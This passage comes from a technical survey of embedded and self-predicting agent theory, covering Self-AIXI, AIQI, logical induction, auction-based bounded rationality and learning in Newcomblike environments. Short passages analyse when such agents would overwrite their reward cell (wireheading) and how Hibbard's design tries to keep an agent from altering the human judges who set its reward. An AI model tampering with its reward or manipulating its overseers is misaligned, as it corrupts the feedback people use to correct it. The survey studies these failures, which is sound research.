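Self-prediction also brings back the problem of the agent that knows it will take the ten-dollar bill. Self-reflective AIXI never divides by zero, because its mixture assigns every finite history a positive probability. But that probability may become extremely small, and Wyeth leaves open what the agent would then believe about the other bill.

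### The self-trust theorem and its faulty step

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy assumption with a more transparent one. His theorem covered a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true description of both the environment and its own policy. He stated that for every ε above zero, some positive δ is small enough to make the agent's policy ε-optimal. An agent that chooses the best action at each step, and is nearly sure that it will keep doing so, would then be nearly optimal overall.

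Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof begins with the value of taking some action and then following the agent's policy. It replaces the policy's next action with the best next action, on the grounds that the policy always maximises value, and repeats this for each step up to a distant horizon. But the policy maximises *estimated* value. The agent's estimates are reliable for histories that the policy produces, but they can be far too low after an action the agent would not take. The action that looks best to the agent may then not be the best one, so the replacement is invalid.

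The island example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent has one chance to jump. It gives a weight of 0.99 to the true hypothesis, that it stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water, and 0.01 to a policy that jumps and then sinks nine times in ten. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This rules out the true hypothesis, which gave jumping zero probability, so the agent expects to sink with probability 0.9. It therefore stays, as the true hypothesis predicted.

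The true hypothesis still drops out if the second weight is lowered from 0.01 to one in a million. However strongly the agent trusts its self-model, that trust applies only to the actions it actually takes. Wyeth does not think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that a "cooperative" kind of oracle might repair it.

### Exploration as a repair

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the off-policy assumption by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ at each step and otherwise make its usual one-step choice. The true hypothesis about the agent then gives every action a positive probability, so the agent no longer rules out that hypothesis when it considers jumping.

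With two actions and τ = 0.02, the agent takes each action with probability at least 0.01, so any particular sequence of k actions has probability at least 0.01ᵏ. The agent's predictions become accurate on the histories it generates. Since every short sequence of actions has some minimum probability, the predictions must become accurate for all of them, including those the agent would normally avoid. Discounting makes errors about the distant future unimportant.

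Kim and Lee conclude that if the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the agent's own policy, then with probability 1 the value of its policy in that environment eventually stays within about ε of the best possible value. ε depends on τ, because random actions reduce reward.

They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which predicts only how much reward it will get over a fixed number of steps after each possible action. It has no separate model of its environment or its policy. Its predictions still involve self-reference, since the reward depends on what AIQI does later, and a reflective oracle again provides a suitable class of hypotheses. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, their theorem allows AIQI to explore in at most one step in a thousand.

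AIQI learns from its own behaviour, which becomes a drawback when it has to learn from another agent's. If its data came from a robot that always docked in step two, it would learn how much each first action is worth when followed by docking. Kim and Lee prove that in some such cases AIQI stays well short of optimal, even though another policy could become optimal using the same data.

Constant exploration can also harm the agent. A robot that can always reach a staircase within a few steps will sooner or later drive down it. In this theorem, as in the one about Thompson sampling, the robot's performance is then compared only with the best it could still achieve from the bottom of the stairs. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker criterion for Self-AIXI, and noted that agents meeting certain stronger criteria are certain to die.

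### One model of agent and world

The designs described so far concern a single agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., November 2025) applies self-prediction to agents that interact. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each consisting of an environment and the agent's own policy. The environment may contain other learning agents. An agent can either plan ahead or use a one-step choice like Self-AIXI's.

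Because the beliefs are joint, an agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two robots each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Suppose also that each robot expects the other to match its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes. It then values cooperating at 0.6q and defecting at 1 − 0.8q, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. Two identical copies can each take q to be 1, in which case both cooperate. A causal decision theorist would defect whatever the value of q, because its choice has no effect on the other robot's.

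The agents do not need access to each other's code to form such beliefs. Their prior assigns higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and the description of a universe in which two robots run the same program needs to include that program only once. The paper proves that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

The paper replaces Nash equilibrium with two solution concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy must be optimal given the actual similarities between the agents.

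The paper proves that agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within ε, if their hypotheses include the universe they are in. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. For example, if two identical robots each believe the other will defect no matter what, both will defect and never observe anything that contradicts this belief. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, although each robot would earn three times as much if both cooperated.

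The paper constructs a Reflective Universal Inductor to show that suitable hypotheses exist. This predictor, an alternative to a reflective oracle, can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use it.

### Which of these agents are optimal

The theorems use several meanings of "optimal", and some of their assumptions are much easier to meet than others.

| Agent | What is proved about its behaviour | Assumptions |
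|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | nothing about its reward; a normalised version learns to predict | deterministic, computable environment |
| Self-AIXI | its value approaches the best possible in its mixture of environments | own policy among its hypotheses; sensible off-policy |
| Self-AIXI with exploration, AIQI | within ε of the best possible in the true environment, in the long run | true environment and own policy (for AIQI, own returns) among its hypotheses |
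| Self-reflective AIXI | no general result, since the self-trust theorem is broken | – |
| Agents with beliefs about universes | ε-best responses to their own beliefs, in the long run | true universe among their hypotheses |

A reflective oracle provides suitable hypotheses for both versions of Self-AIXI and for AIQI. But according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

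Matching AIXI also does not guarantee doing well in the true environment. Kim and Lee note that for ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is guaranteed to end up within ε of the best possible value in every computable environment. Their exploring agents can do so for any ε above zero, because they keep testing alternatives that AIXI may never try.

All these agents have unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a computable universe could have. Wyeth acknowledges the risk of constructing a "theory of nothing". He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power, since an agent like AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

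The differences between the agents would affect whether they tamper with their reward. Suppose a robot has to open a panel, which earns no reward, before it can overwrite its reward cell. AIXI would do both if it expected this to bring the most reward. Self-AIXI would open the panel only if it also predicted that it would then overwrite the cell. If the panel is always within reach, the exploring version will eventually do both by chance. By Kim and Lee's theorem, its policy must eventually include overwriting the cell if leaving the cell alone would reduce its expected reward by more than ε.

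## Finite agents with limited computing power

A real cleaning robot has a fixed amount of memory and must act within seconds. Because its memory is fixed, the halting problem for its programs is solvable in principle, but only by a larger machine with far more time.

### Halting on a machine with n bits

Suppose a deterministic machine has n bits of memory and receives no input. It has 2ⁿ possible states, and each state determines the next. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever. It must therefore halt or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps, so we can find out whether it halts by running it for that long.

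For 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe to take that many steps. Some machines do run for that long, such as a 300-bit counter that starts at zero, passes through every state and halts at its highest value. It is easy to see from the counter's program that it will halt, but no known method can quickly decide whether any given program will. Deciding whether a program halts within a given amount of memory is PSPACE-complete, like planning with partially observed states.

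The check also needs more memory than the machine it checks, because it has to store that machine's n bits and a step count of up to n bits. A cleverer method might need less, but Turing's argument sets a lower limit. If a checker for all n-bit machines fitted into n bits with a little room to spare, an n-bit program could run it on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted. Deciding whether any given n-bit machine halts therefore takes a separate machine that is at least about as large.

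A robot also receives sensor readings, so it can return to an earlier internal state and then do something new. The argument applies only to the robot together with everything that affects it, where n is the number of bits needed to describe the whole system.

Finite memory guarantees that a best program exists, because only finitely many programs fit on the machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) call a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better, and they use this as their standard of rationality. They suspect, but have not proved, that designs that would act perfectly with unlimited speed are poor starting points for finding such programs. Wyeth thinks that a complete theory of embedded agents would have to supply something like the optimal program for a given physical machine, and that even an approximate solution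 would seem to solve AI in practice.

### Code, running state and result

An agent's model of itself might include its code, its full running state, or the result of its current computation before that computation finishes.

The code is usually small compared with the memory, and a program can obtain its own text by quining.

The full running state is the content of the entire memory at one moment. A robot with a million bits of memory would need a million bits for a complete copy, which leaves no room for a program to use the copy. Writing the copy would also change the state. Compression helps if the memory is mostly empty or repetitive, but most of the 2ⁿ possible states have no description much shorter than n bits. The robot could instead store an indirect description, such as "this program, with these observations, after a million steps". That may be short, but to work out the content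 of a particular cell from it, the robot would have to rerun the million steps. (It can of course look at the cell itself.)

The result of the computation may be a single bit, such as "sweep" or "dock", which easily fits in the agent's memory but is hard to get early. Suppose a forecaster F takes the text of any program and a number t, and correctly reports the program's output after t steps, but needs only t/2 steps to do so. We could write a program that obtains its own text, runs F on it for some large t and outputs the opposite of F's answer. This program would finish soon after step t/2, before step t, so F's answer would be wrong. Therefore, no forecaster that works for all programs can be twice as fast as the programs it forecasts, if both run on the same kind of machine.

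The same reasoning underlies the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. In its usual form, it states that a machine given substantially more than T × log T steps can solve problems that no machine can solve in T steps. The logarithm appears because a general-purpose machine can simulate t steps of another machine in about t × log t steps. Running a program is therefore close to the fastest general way to predict what it will do.

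Some programs are much easier to predict than to run, like one that does an hour of arithmetic and then answers "no" whatever the result. But if a robot takes eight seconds to decide and a shortcut would reveal its decision after two, the designer could replace the eight-second program with the shortcut. A well-designed program has few such shortcuts, so an agent predicting itself has to use approximate methods.

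### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that learns a model of its own success. Hibbard starts from AIXI, which is uncomputable partly because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that may never halt. He argues that the universe is finite, and he allows only programs that are certain to halt as hypotheses. These programs may use random numbers, but every array has a fixed size, no function may call itself, and the number of times each loop repeats is set before it begins.

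After each step, the agent explains its history with the single program q that maximises the probability q gives to that history, multiplied by 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q in bits. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin program gives them 0.125, so the agent prefers it if it is even one bit shorter. After 80 ones and 20 zeros, however, the first program gives the data a probability about 200 million times higher, so the agent prefers it even if it is a few bits longer.

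This search is finite. Once the agent finds a program with a score of 2⁻⁵⁰, it can ignore all programs longer than 50 bits, because their scores must be lower. Since every remaining program finishes, the agent can calculate each one's score.

The agent could then plan ahead with this model, but the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of steps. A practical agent would have to approximate, and would benefit from extra memory or speed. To evaluate such an upgrade by planning, it would have to work out what its faster version would do, which the slower version can't do in time.

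Hibbard avoids this by having the agent learn from past values. For every earlier step i, the agent adds up the discounted rewards it received from step i onwards, then scales up the sum to estimate an infinite future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ gives about 6.7, out of a possible 10. The agent stores these values with its recorded observations and looks for a program that explains both. It uses this program to predict the value that would follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

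The calculation is not circular because the past values are already fixed when the agent uses them. The agent never needs the result of its present deliberation as an input, and its self-model is only an approximation learned from a limited history. Hibbard compares this with predicting how well a chess program will play if it searches more moves ahead. Ferreira found a fairly regular relationship between search depth and playing strength, so one can estimate an improved program's strength before building it. Similarly, a robot that has seen upgrades help other robots could predict that an upgrade would help it too.

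Hibbard's agent relies on one hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all of its hypotheses. Like Self-AIXI, Hibbard's agent looks only one action ahead, and the values it assigns to actions depend on how it has behaved before. The two-step cleaning robot would therefore undervalue emptying its bag if it had always docked afterwards. Hibbard does not prove that such an agent corrects this mistake or approaches an optimal policy. Although the calculation is finite, it requires too much computation to carry out exactly.

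His second aim is to stop the agent from corrupting the source of its reward, which in his proposal is human judgement. An agent that always uses people's latest values has a reason to make people easier to please. If it instead uses values from a fixed moment for each decision, and its designers keep moving that moment forward, it has a reason to remove the rule that updates the moment.

Hibbard's solution is to have people from before and after an action judge the same events, as simulated by the agent's model. Suppose people would rate a certain week at 0.6 before the action and the same week at 0.9 after it. The difference suggests that the action changed the judges, so the agent records a value of 0 for that action. Hibbard considers applying this test to every later moment, to the average over later moments, or to the trend. The agent then has to learn from these zeros to avoid similar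 actions. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

### Betting on unfinished computations

An agent can also know every detail of a calculation and still be uncertain about its result. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

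*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements.

Traders in this market are programs that buy and sell based on the prices and run in time polynomial in n on day n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them. For example, the price of a statement must converge, because if it rose and fell by a noticeable amount forever, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high. *A Formal Approach to the Problem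 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists twelve desirable properties of a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The market was designed only to be computable and resist exploitation, and the other ten properties follow.

On each day n, the algorithm takes the first n programs in a list of all traders, limits their losses and combines them into one large trader, with less weight for traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader cannot profit. Such prices exist because traders may only change their orders gradually as prices change. If the combined trader is buying, the algorithm can raise the price until the trader stops or the price reaches $1, where buying brings no profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all statements at once. The algorithm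 tries lists of prices one by one until it finds one that limits the combined trader's profit that day to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The trader's total profit therefore never exceeds $1.

Logical inductors also handle predictions that affect the agent. Suppose traders can buy and sell the statement "the robot sweeps on day n" for each day n, and the robot sweeps if that day's price is below 50 cents and doesn't sweep otherwise. As n grows, the price approaches 50 cents, because traders would profit by buying if it were clearly lower and by selling if it were clearly higher. A reflective oracle gives the robot's control program C the same odds, but a logical inductor produces them with an ordinary program. Someone who computes the day's price exactly can still tell whether the robot will sweep.

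The results about halting are similar. They apply to any sequence of programs, one for each day, that another program can write down quickly. If all of them halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1, even if the programs run for an enormous time. If the theorem prover can prove that they all run forever, the price approaches zero. If they run forever but no proof exists, that price may stay above zero, but the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" still approaches zero for any computable function f. These results do not contradict the time hierarchy theorem, because the price may be badly wrong for any particular program.

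The criterion places no restriction on the prices on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. Nor can any program calculate, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a deadline after which the statement's price will stay above that level. Such a program would make it possible to determine whether any given statement is provable, which is as hard as the halting problem. One could search for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement always settles somewhere below $1.

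Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do nor useful estimates of how much computation a task requires. Wyeth similarly complains that later proposals for decision-making under this kind of uncertainty take exponential time, although they outperform every polynomial-time method.

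The theory still gives an agent graded confidence, which proof-based agents lack. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the theory as a way for an agent to judge how likely another program is to cooperate before a proof or disproof is available.

### An auction among hypotheses

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements still needs a way to choose actions. If it uses a logical inductor to estimate the outcome of each action, it again has to reason about actions it is nearly certain not to take, as in the choice between five dollars and ten. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

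Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent can't know the value of both options and take the better one, because the option it doesn't take always pays more. Its regret, the difference between what the other option would have paid and what it received, is 0.5 whichever option it chooses. Many learning algorithms aim to bring average regret to zero, which a deterministic agent can't do here. Random choice can help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so they want the agent to learn to take the first.

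The agent faces a long series of decisions and has a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. For example, one hypothesis might recommend the first option and promise 0.5, while another recommends the second and promises 1. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to show that the promises are unreliable, meaning that the rewards fall short of them by a total that grows without limit.

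An auction satisfies both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option loses its whole bid each time it wins. One that promises 0.5 for the first option breaks even and can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can bid again after losing its whole balance. The allowances shrink over time, and in the long run the agent takes the first option in almost every round.

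How quickly the agent tests a hypothesis depends on these allowances. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues give, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate enough from allowances alone to bid 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), it would need about 660 rounds. The conditions also permit this schedule, but larger allowances let the agent overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

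Suppose that in every round the agent could quickly identify an option that yields a reward of at least 0.7 whenever the agent takes it. The main guarantee is that the agent's average reward will then eventually be at least about 0.7, though the agent may achieve this by taking other options. A similar result covers options whose rewards are predetermined but look random to the agent. If an option's reward is 1 or 0 according to a remote binary digit of π, and the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to value the option at 0.5.

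These guarantees also apply when something in the environment predicts the agent. In the earlier example, the supervisor gives the robot 1 point for a forecast that it will dock, and the agent with a reflective oracle swept and earned only 0.2. If the robot faces this choice every day and the forecasts are correct, it gets 1 point each day it docks. A boundedly rational inductive agent therefore comes to earn nearly 1 point per day on average, so it docks almost every day.

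The same guarantee can lead to wireheading. If the robot can overwrite its reward cell for an immediate reward of 1 in every round, and nothing else gives a reward above 0.7, it will eventually overwrite the cell in almost every round. But the theory covers only the reward in the current round, so if the robot first had to spend a round opening a panel for no reward, the guarantee would not lead it to do so.

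Such an agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes but can't be eliminated. Without it, a hypothesis could run a copy of the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and predict a higher reward than the agent's estimate. The agent would never follow these recommendations and so never test them, which violates the second condition.

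To meet Russell and Subramanian's standard, someone has to find the best program for a machine. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their own agents are easier to construct but behave sensibly only in the limit. Their criterion also allows many outcomes in games. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only the current round, but they can also settle near any other outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

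### Agents much smaller than their world

Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality start from limits on computing time, while research on continual learning, in which a system keeps updating what it has learned, starts from the size of the world. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, proposed in 2024, says that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

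A small agent may do best to keep replacing what it knows. Suppose a robot cleans a building of 1000 rooms but can store the plans of only ten. If it keeps the same ten plans forever, it will usually be in a room it knows nothing about. It will do much better if it stores the plans of nearby rooms and overwrites them as it moves, which researchers call tracking. This procedure is still a single policy in the terminology used here, because it determines an action for every history. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a best policy existing for a given machine, and predicts that the robot's stored knowledge will keep changing under that policy.

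*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the size limit from embedding. Its example of a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could contain an agent. However large the patch, it has a finite number of states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce.

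In place of reward, Lewandowski and colleagues propose that the agent maximise a quantity they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the behaviour, and "behaviour" covers both inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because both terms are small. An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss also scores about zero, because the past does not help predict the future and both terms are large. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score depends on the agent's capacity.

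K is uncomputable in general. Trying every program gives a version of K for a finite machine, but this takes more resources than the machine has. The agent uses prediction errors instead. It compares the errors its current predictor would make if it stopped learning now with the errors it makes if it keeps learning, and seeks behaviour that makes the difference large.

An agent that stops learning is always suboptimal under this measure, partly by definition, because the two errors are then the same and the score is zero. The original formula lacks this property, since a machine that endlessly replays a stored random recording of 1000 bits would score about 1000 without adapting to anything. Neither version shows that an agent maximising ordinary reward must keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that interactivity measures the ability to adapt, and that an agent able to sustain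 a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximises reward.

They tested the measure on neural networks that observed only their own previous actions. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. Adding layers raised their scores considerably, and widening them raised the scores slightly. Networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear component, soon collapsed to low scores and produced actions with no predictable pattern. These networks could not keep generating experience that was both new and learnable, even though they completely controlled what they observed.

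The big world hypothesis might fail for some environments if large models can compress them well enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), according to which different neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If they do, an agent trained on sufficiently varied simulated worlds might transfer its skills to the real world without further training. If the big world hypothesis is right, the agent would still have to decide what to remember and what to forget.

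## What learning converges to when the environment responds to the policy

Most of the agents discussed so far choose actions by calculating from a model of the world. Reinforcement learning systems often take the simpler approach of starting with some policy, acting on it, and shifting it towards whatever brought more reward. If the environment responds to the policy itself, this process can settle on a policy that earns less reward than another the agent could have followed.

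Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. A predictor has read the agent's program and knows the probability p that the agent picks A. Picking A gives a reward of 10(1 − p), and picking B always gives a reward of 4.

A learner that compares the two actions at its current policy raises p when A yields more and lowers it when B does. At p = 0.2, A yields 8, so p rises, and at p = 0.8, A yields 2, so p falls. The learner can settle only at p = 0.6, where both actions yield 4.

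One can also score each policy as a whole. A policy that picks A with probability p earns on average

V(p) = p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 + 6p − 10p²

The average reward is highest at p = 0.3, where it equals 4.9. But a learner that compares actions would not stay there. At p = 0.3, A gives a reward of 7 and B gives 4, so the learner picks A more often. At p = 0.4, A gives only 6 and the average has dropped to 4.8, but A still gives more than B.

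At p = 0.6, an agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour expects 4 from either action, so it has no reason to change. An agent that compares the actions using a reflective oracle would also end up at p = 0.6. Consistency requires only that no action looks better while the policy stays fixed, so a different policy, with different payments, could still be better.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

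Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in the policy would change the average reward, and then move the policy in the direction of improvement. They might therefore be expected to find p = 0.3. The true rate of change is

V′(p) = [10(1 − p) − 4] − 10p

The bracketed term is the gain from picking A slightly more often at the current payments. The last term is the loss from A paying less when it is picked more often. At p = 0.6 the bracketed term is zero and the last term is −6, so the agent would gain by lowering p.

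The standard estimate multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on the action taken, here 1/p for A and −1/(1 − p) for B. Averaged over both actions, this gives 10(1 − p) − 4, which is the bracket without the last term. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the method's assumption that only the policy depends on the parameters being adjusted. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) drops this assumption for cases where people change their data in response to a policy. The gradient then has two parts, one through the policy and one through the data, and the second is harder to estimate.

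More data at p = 0.6 would not help, because every reward there is 4. The learner has to change p, wait for the predictor to adjust, and compare average rewards. The average is 4.275 at p = 0.55 and 3.675 at p = 0.65, which gives the correct slope of −6.

Chen and Huang (2025) make comparisons of this kind in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, like p = 0.6, and performatively optimal if no other policy earns more in the environment which that other policy brings about, like p = 0.3. Earlier work in this field aimed for stable policies by repeated retraining, in which designers deploy a policy, let the environment respond, find the best policy for the new environment and start again.

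In the example, plain retraining never converges. If the agent always picks B, A would pay 10, so the next policy always picks A. A then pays nothing, so the policy after that always picks B. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) add a regulariser, a term that favours less extreme policies, and prove that retraining then converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions. If we subtract 5 × (p² + (1 − p)²) from the reward in the example, each round replaces p with 0.8 − p/2, and p approaches 0.53, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.3.

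Chen and Huang's method reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the regulariser is strong compared with that response. This policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it may not maximise reward alone.

If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Suppose A pays 10 when p is at most 1/2 and nothing otherwise. For p up to 1/2 the agent would do better to always pick A, and above 1/2 it would do better to always pick B, so no policy is stable. There is still a best policy, p = 1/2, which earns 7. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies mixtures of policies as a substitute for a single stable policy in such cases.

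### Learners that can only settle on ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the result that the learner can settle only at p = 0.6. It studies value-based learners, which keep an estimate (a Q-value) of the future reward after each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The environment is a Newcomblike decision process, which is a Markov decision process where the next state and the reward may depend on the policy's probabilities as well as the action taken.

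One of their examples is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, so that other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Its records may show that careful driving is better. But if a whole fleet adopts careful driving and drivers learn this, they may cut in front of the cars more often, and the records would no longer predict how well careful driving works.

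The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. For any fixed p, taking both earns 5 more. But averaged over both choices, the policy earns 5 + 5p, so the optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10, twice as much as always taking both.

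A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best choice when the environment expects that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. They assume that the learner ends up taking the actions with the highest Q-values, and that these values become accurate if the policy converges. As in the A/B example, if some action were better than one the agent was taking, accurate Q-values would eventually reflect this and the policy would change. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes, so no such learner can converge to the optimal policy.

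The accuracy assumption holds for standard algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learning rates are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action. Without continued exploration, a weaker condition applies, which is that the actions the agent still takes must have equal value. Always taking one box meets this condition because it involves only one action. Always picking A in the A/B example also meets it, although that policy earns nothing. A learner that wrongly expected even less from B, and never tried it, could keep picking A. Even the weaker condition excludes the best policy, p = 0.3, because that policy takes both actions and their values differ (7 and 4).

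In Newcomb's problem, what an agent learns depends largely on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. The large sum then tends to be there when the agent takes one box, so ordinary learning finds the better action. The difficulty arises when the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, because the sum is then equally likely to be there whichever action the agent draws.

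Ratifiable policies can also be optimal. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. In Bell and colleagues' version, meeting Death pays 5 in Aleppo and nothing in Damascus, and avoiding him pays 10 in either city. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both the only ratifiable policy and the optimal one.

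### Learning that never settles

Every Newcomblike process that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that proves reflective oracles exist. A learner may still fail to converge to one.

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value except for a small share of random exploration, so it can't settle on p = 0.6. Suppose it explores 1% of the time and uses the average of past rewards as its Q-value. While it mostly picks B, its rare tries of A each give a reward of 9.9, which raises A's average until it exceeds B's. The learner then switches to A, whose reward falls to 0.1, and A's average quickly drops below 4. The policy keeps jumping between p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. Because the learner has to wait for rare explorations to return to A but abandons it quickly, it picks A on about one step in forty, and its average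 reward is about 4.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's action frequencies converge as its exploration fades, every action with a positive limiting frequency must yield the same reward when the agent always takes that action. Here, always taking A yields 0 and always taking B yields 4, so the frequencies can't converge to a mix that includes both.

Softmax learners change their probabilities gradually, giving more to actions with higher Q-values, and become greedier as a parameter called the temperature falls. In 20,000 or more simulated runs for each cooling schedule, they reliably found the 2/3 policy in the Aleppo problem if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. Near that policy, whichever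 action the agent takes slightly more often also yields slightly more reward, so any small imbalance grows. Once any action's probability drops below 1/4, each action's reward depends on how often the agent takes the next action in a cycle, and the policy keeps changing.

Learning may also fail to converge in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither these learners nor slowly cooling softmax learners converge in this game.

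These theorems cover learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work and mention the alternative of learning a function that predicts the reward of a whole policy. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents some of its uncertainty as a set of models, without assigning them probabilities, and maximises the expected reward under the worst of them. It finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far the implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, and its designers tell the agent which type of environment it is in.

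### Agents whose actions are modified

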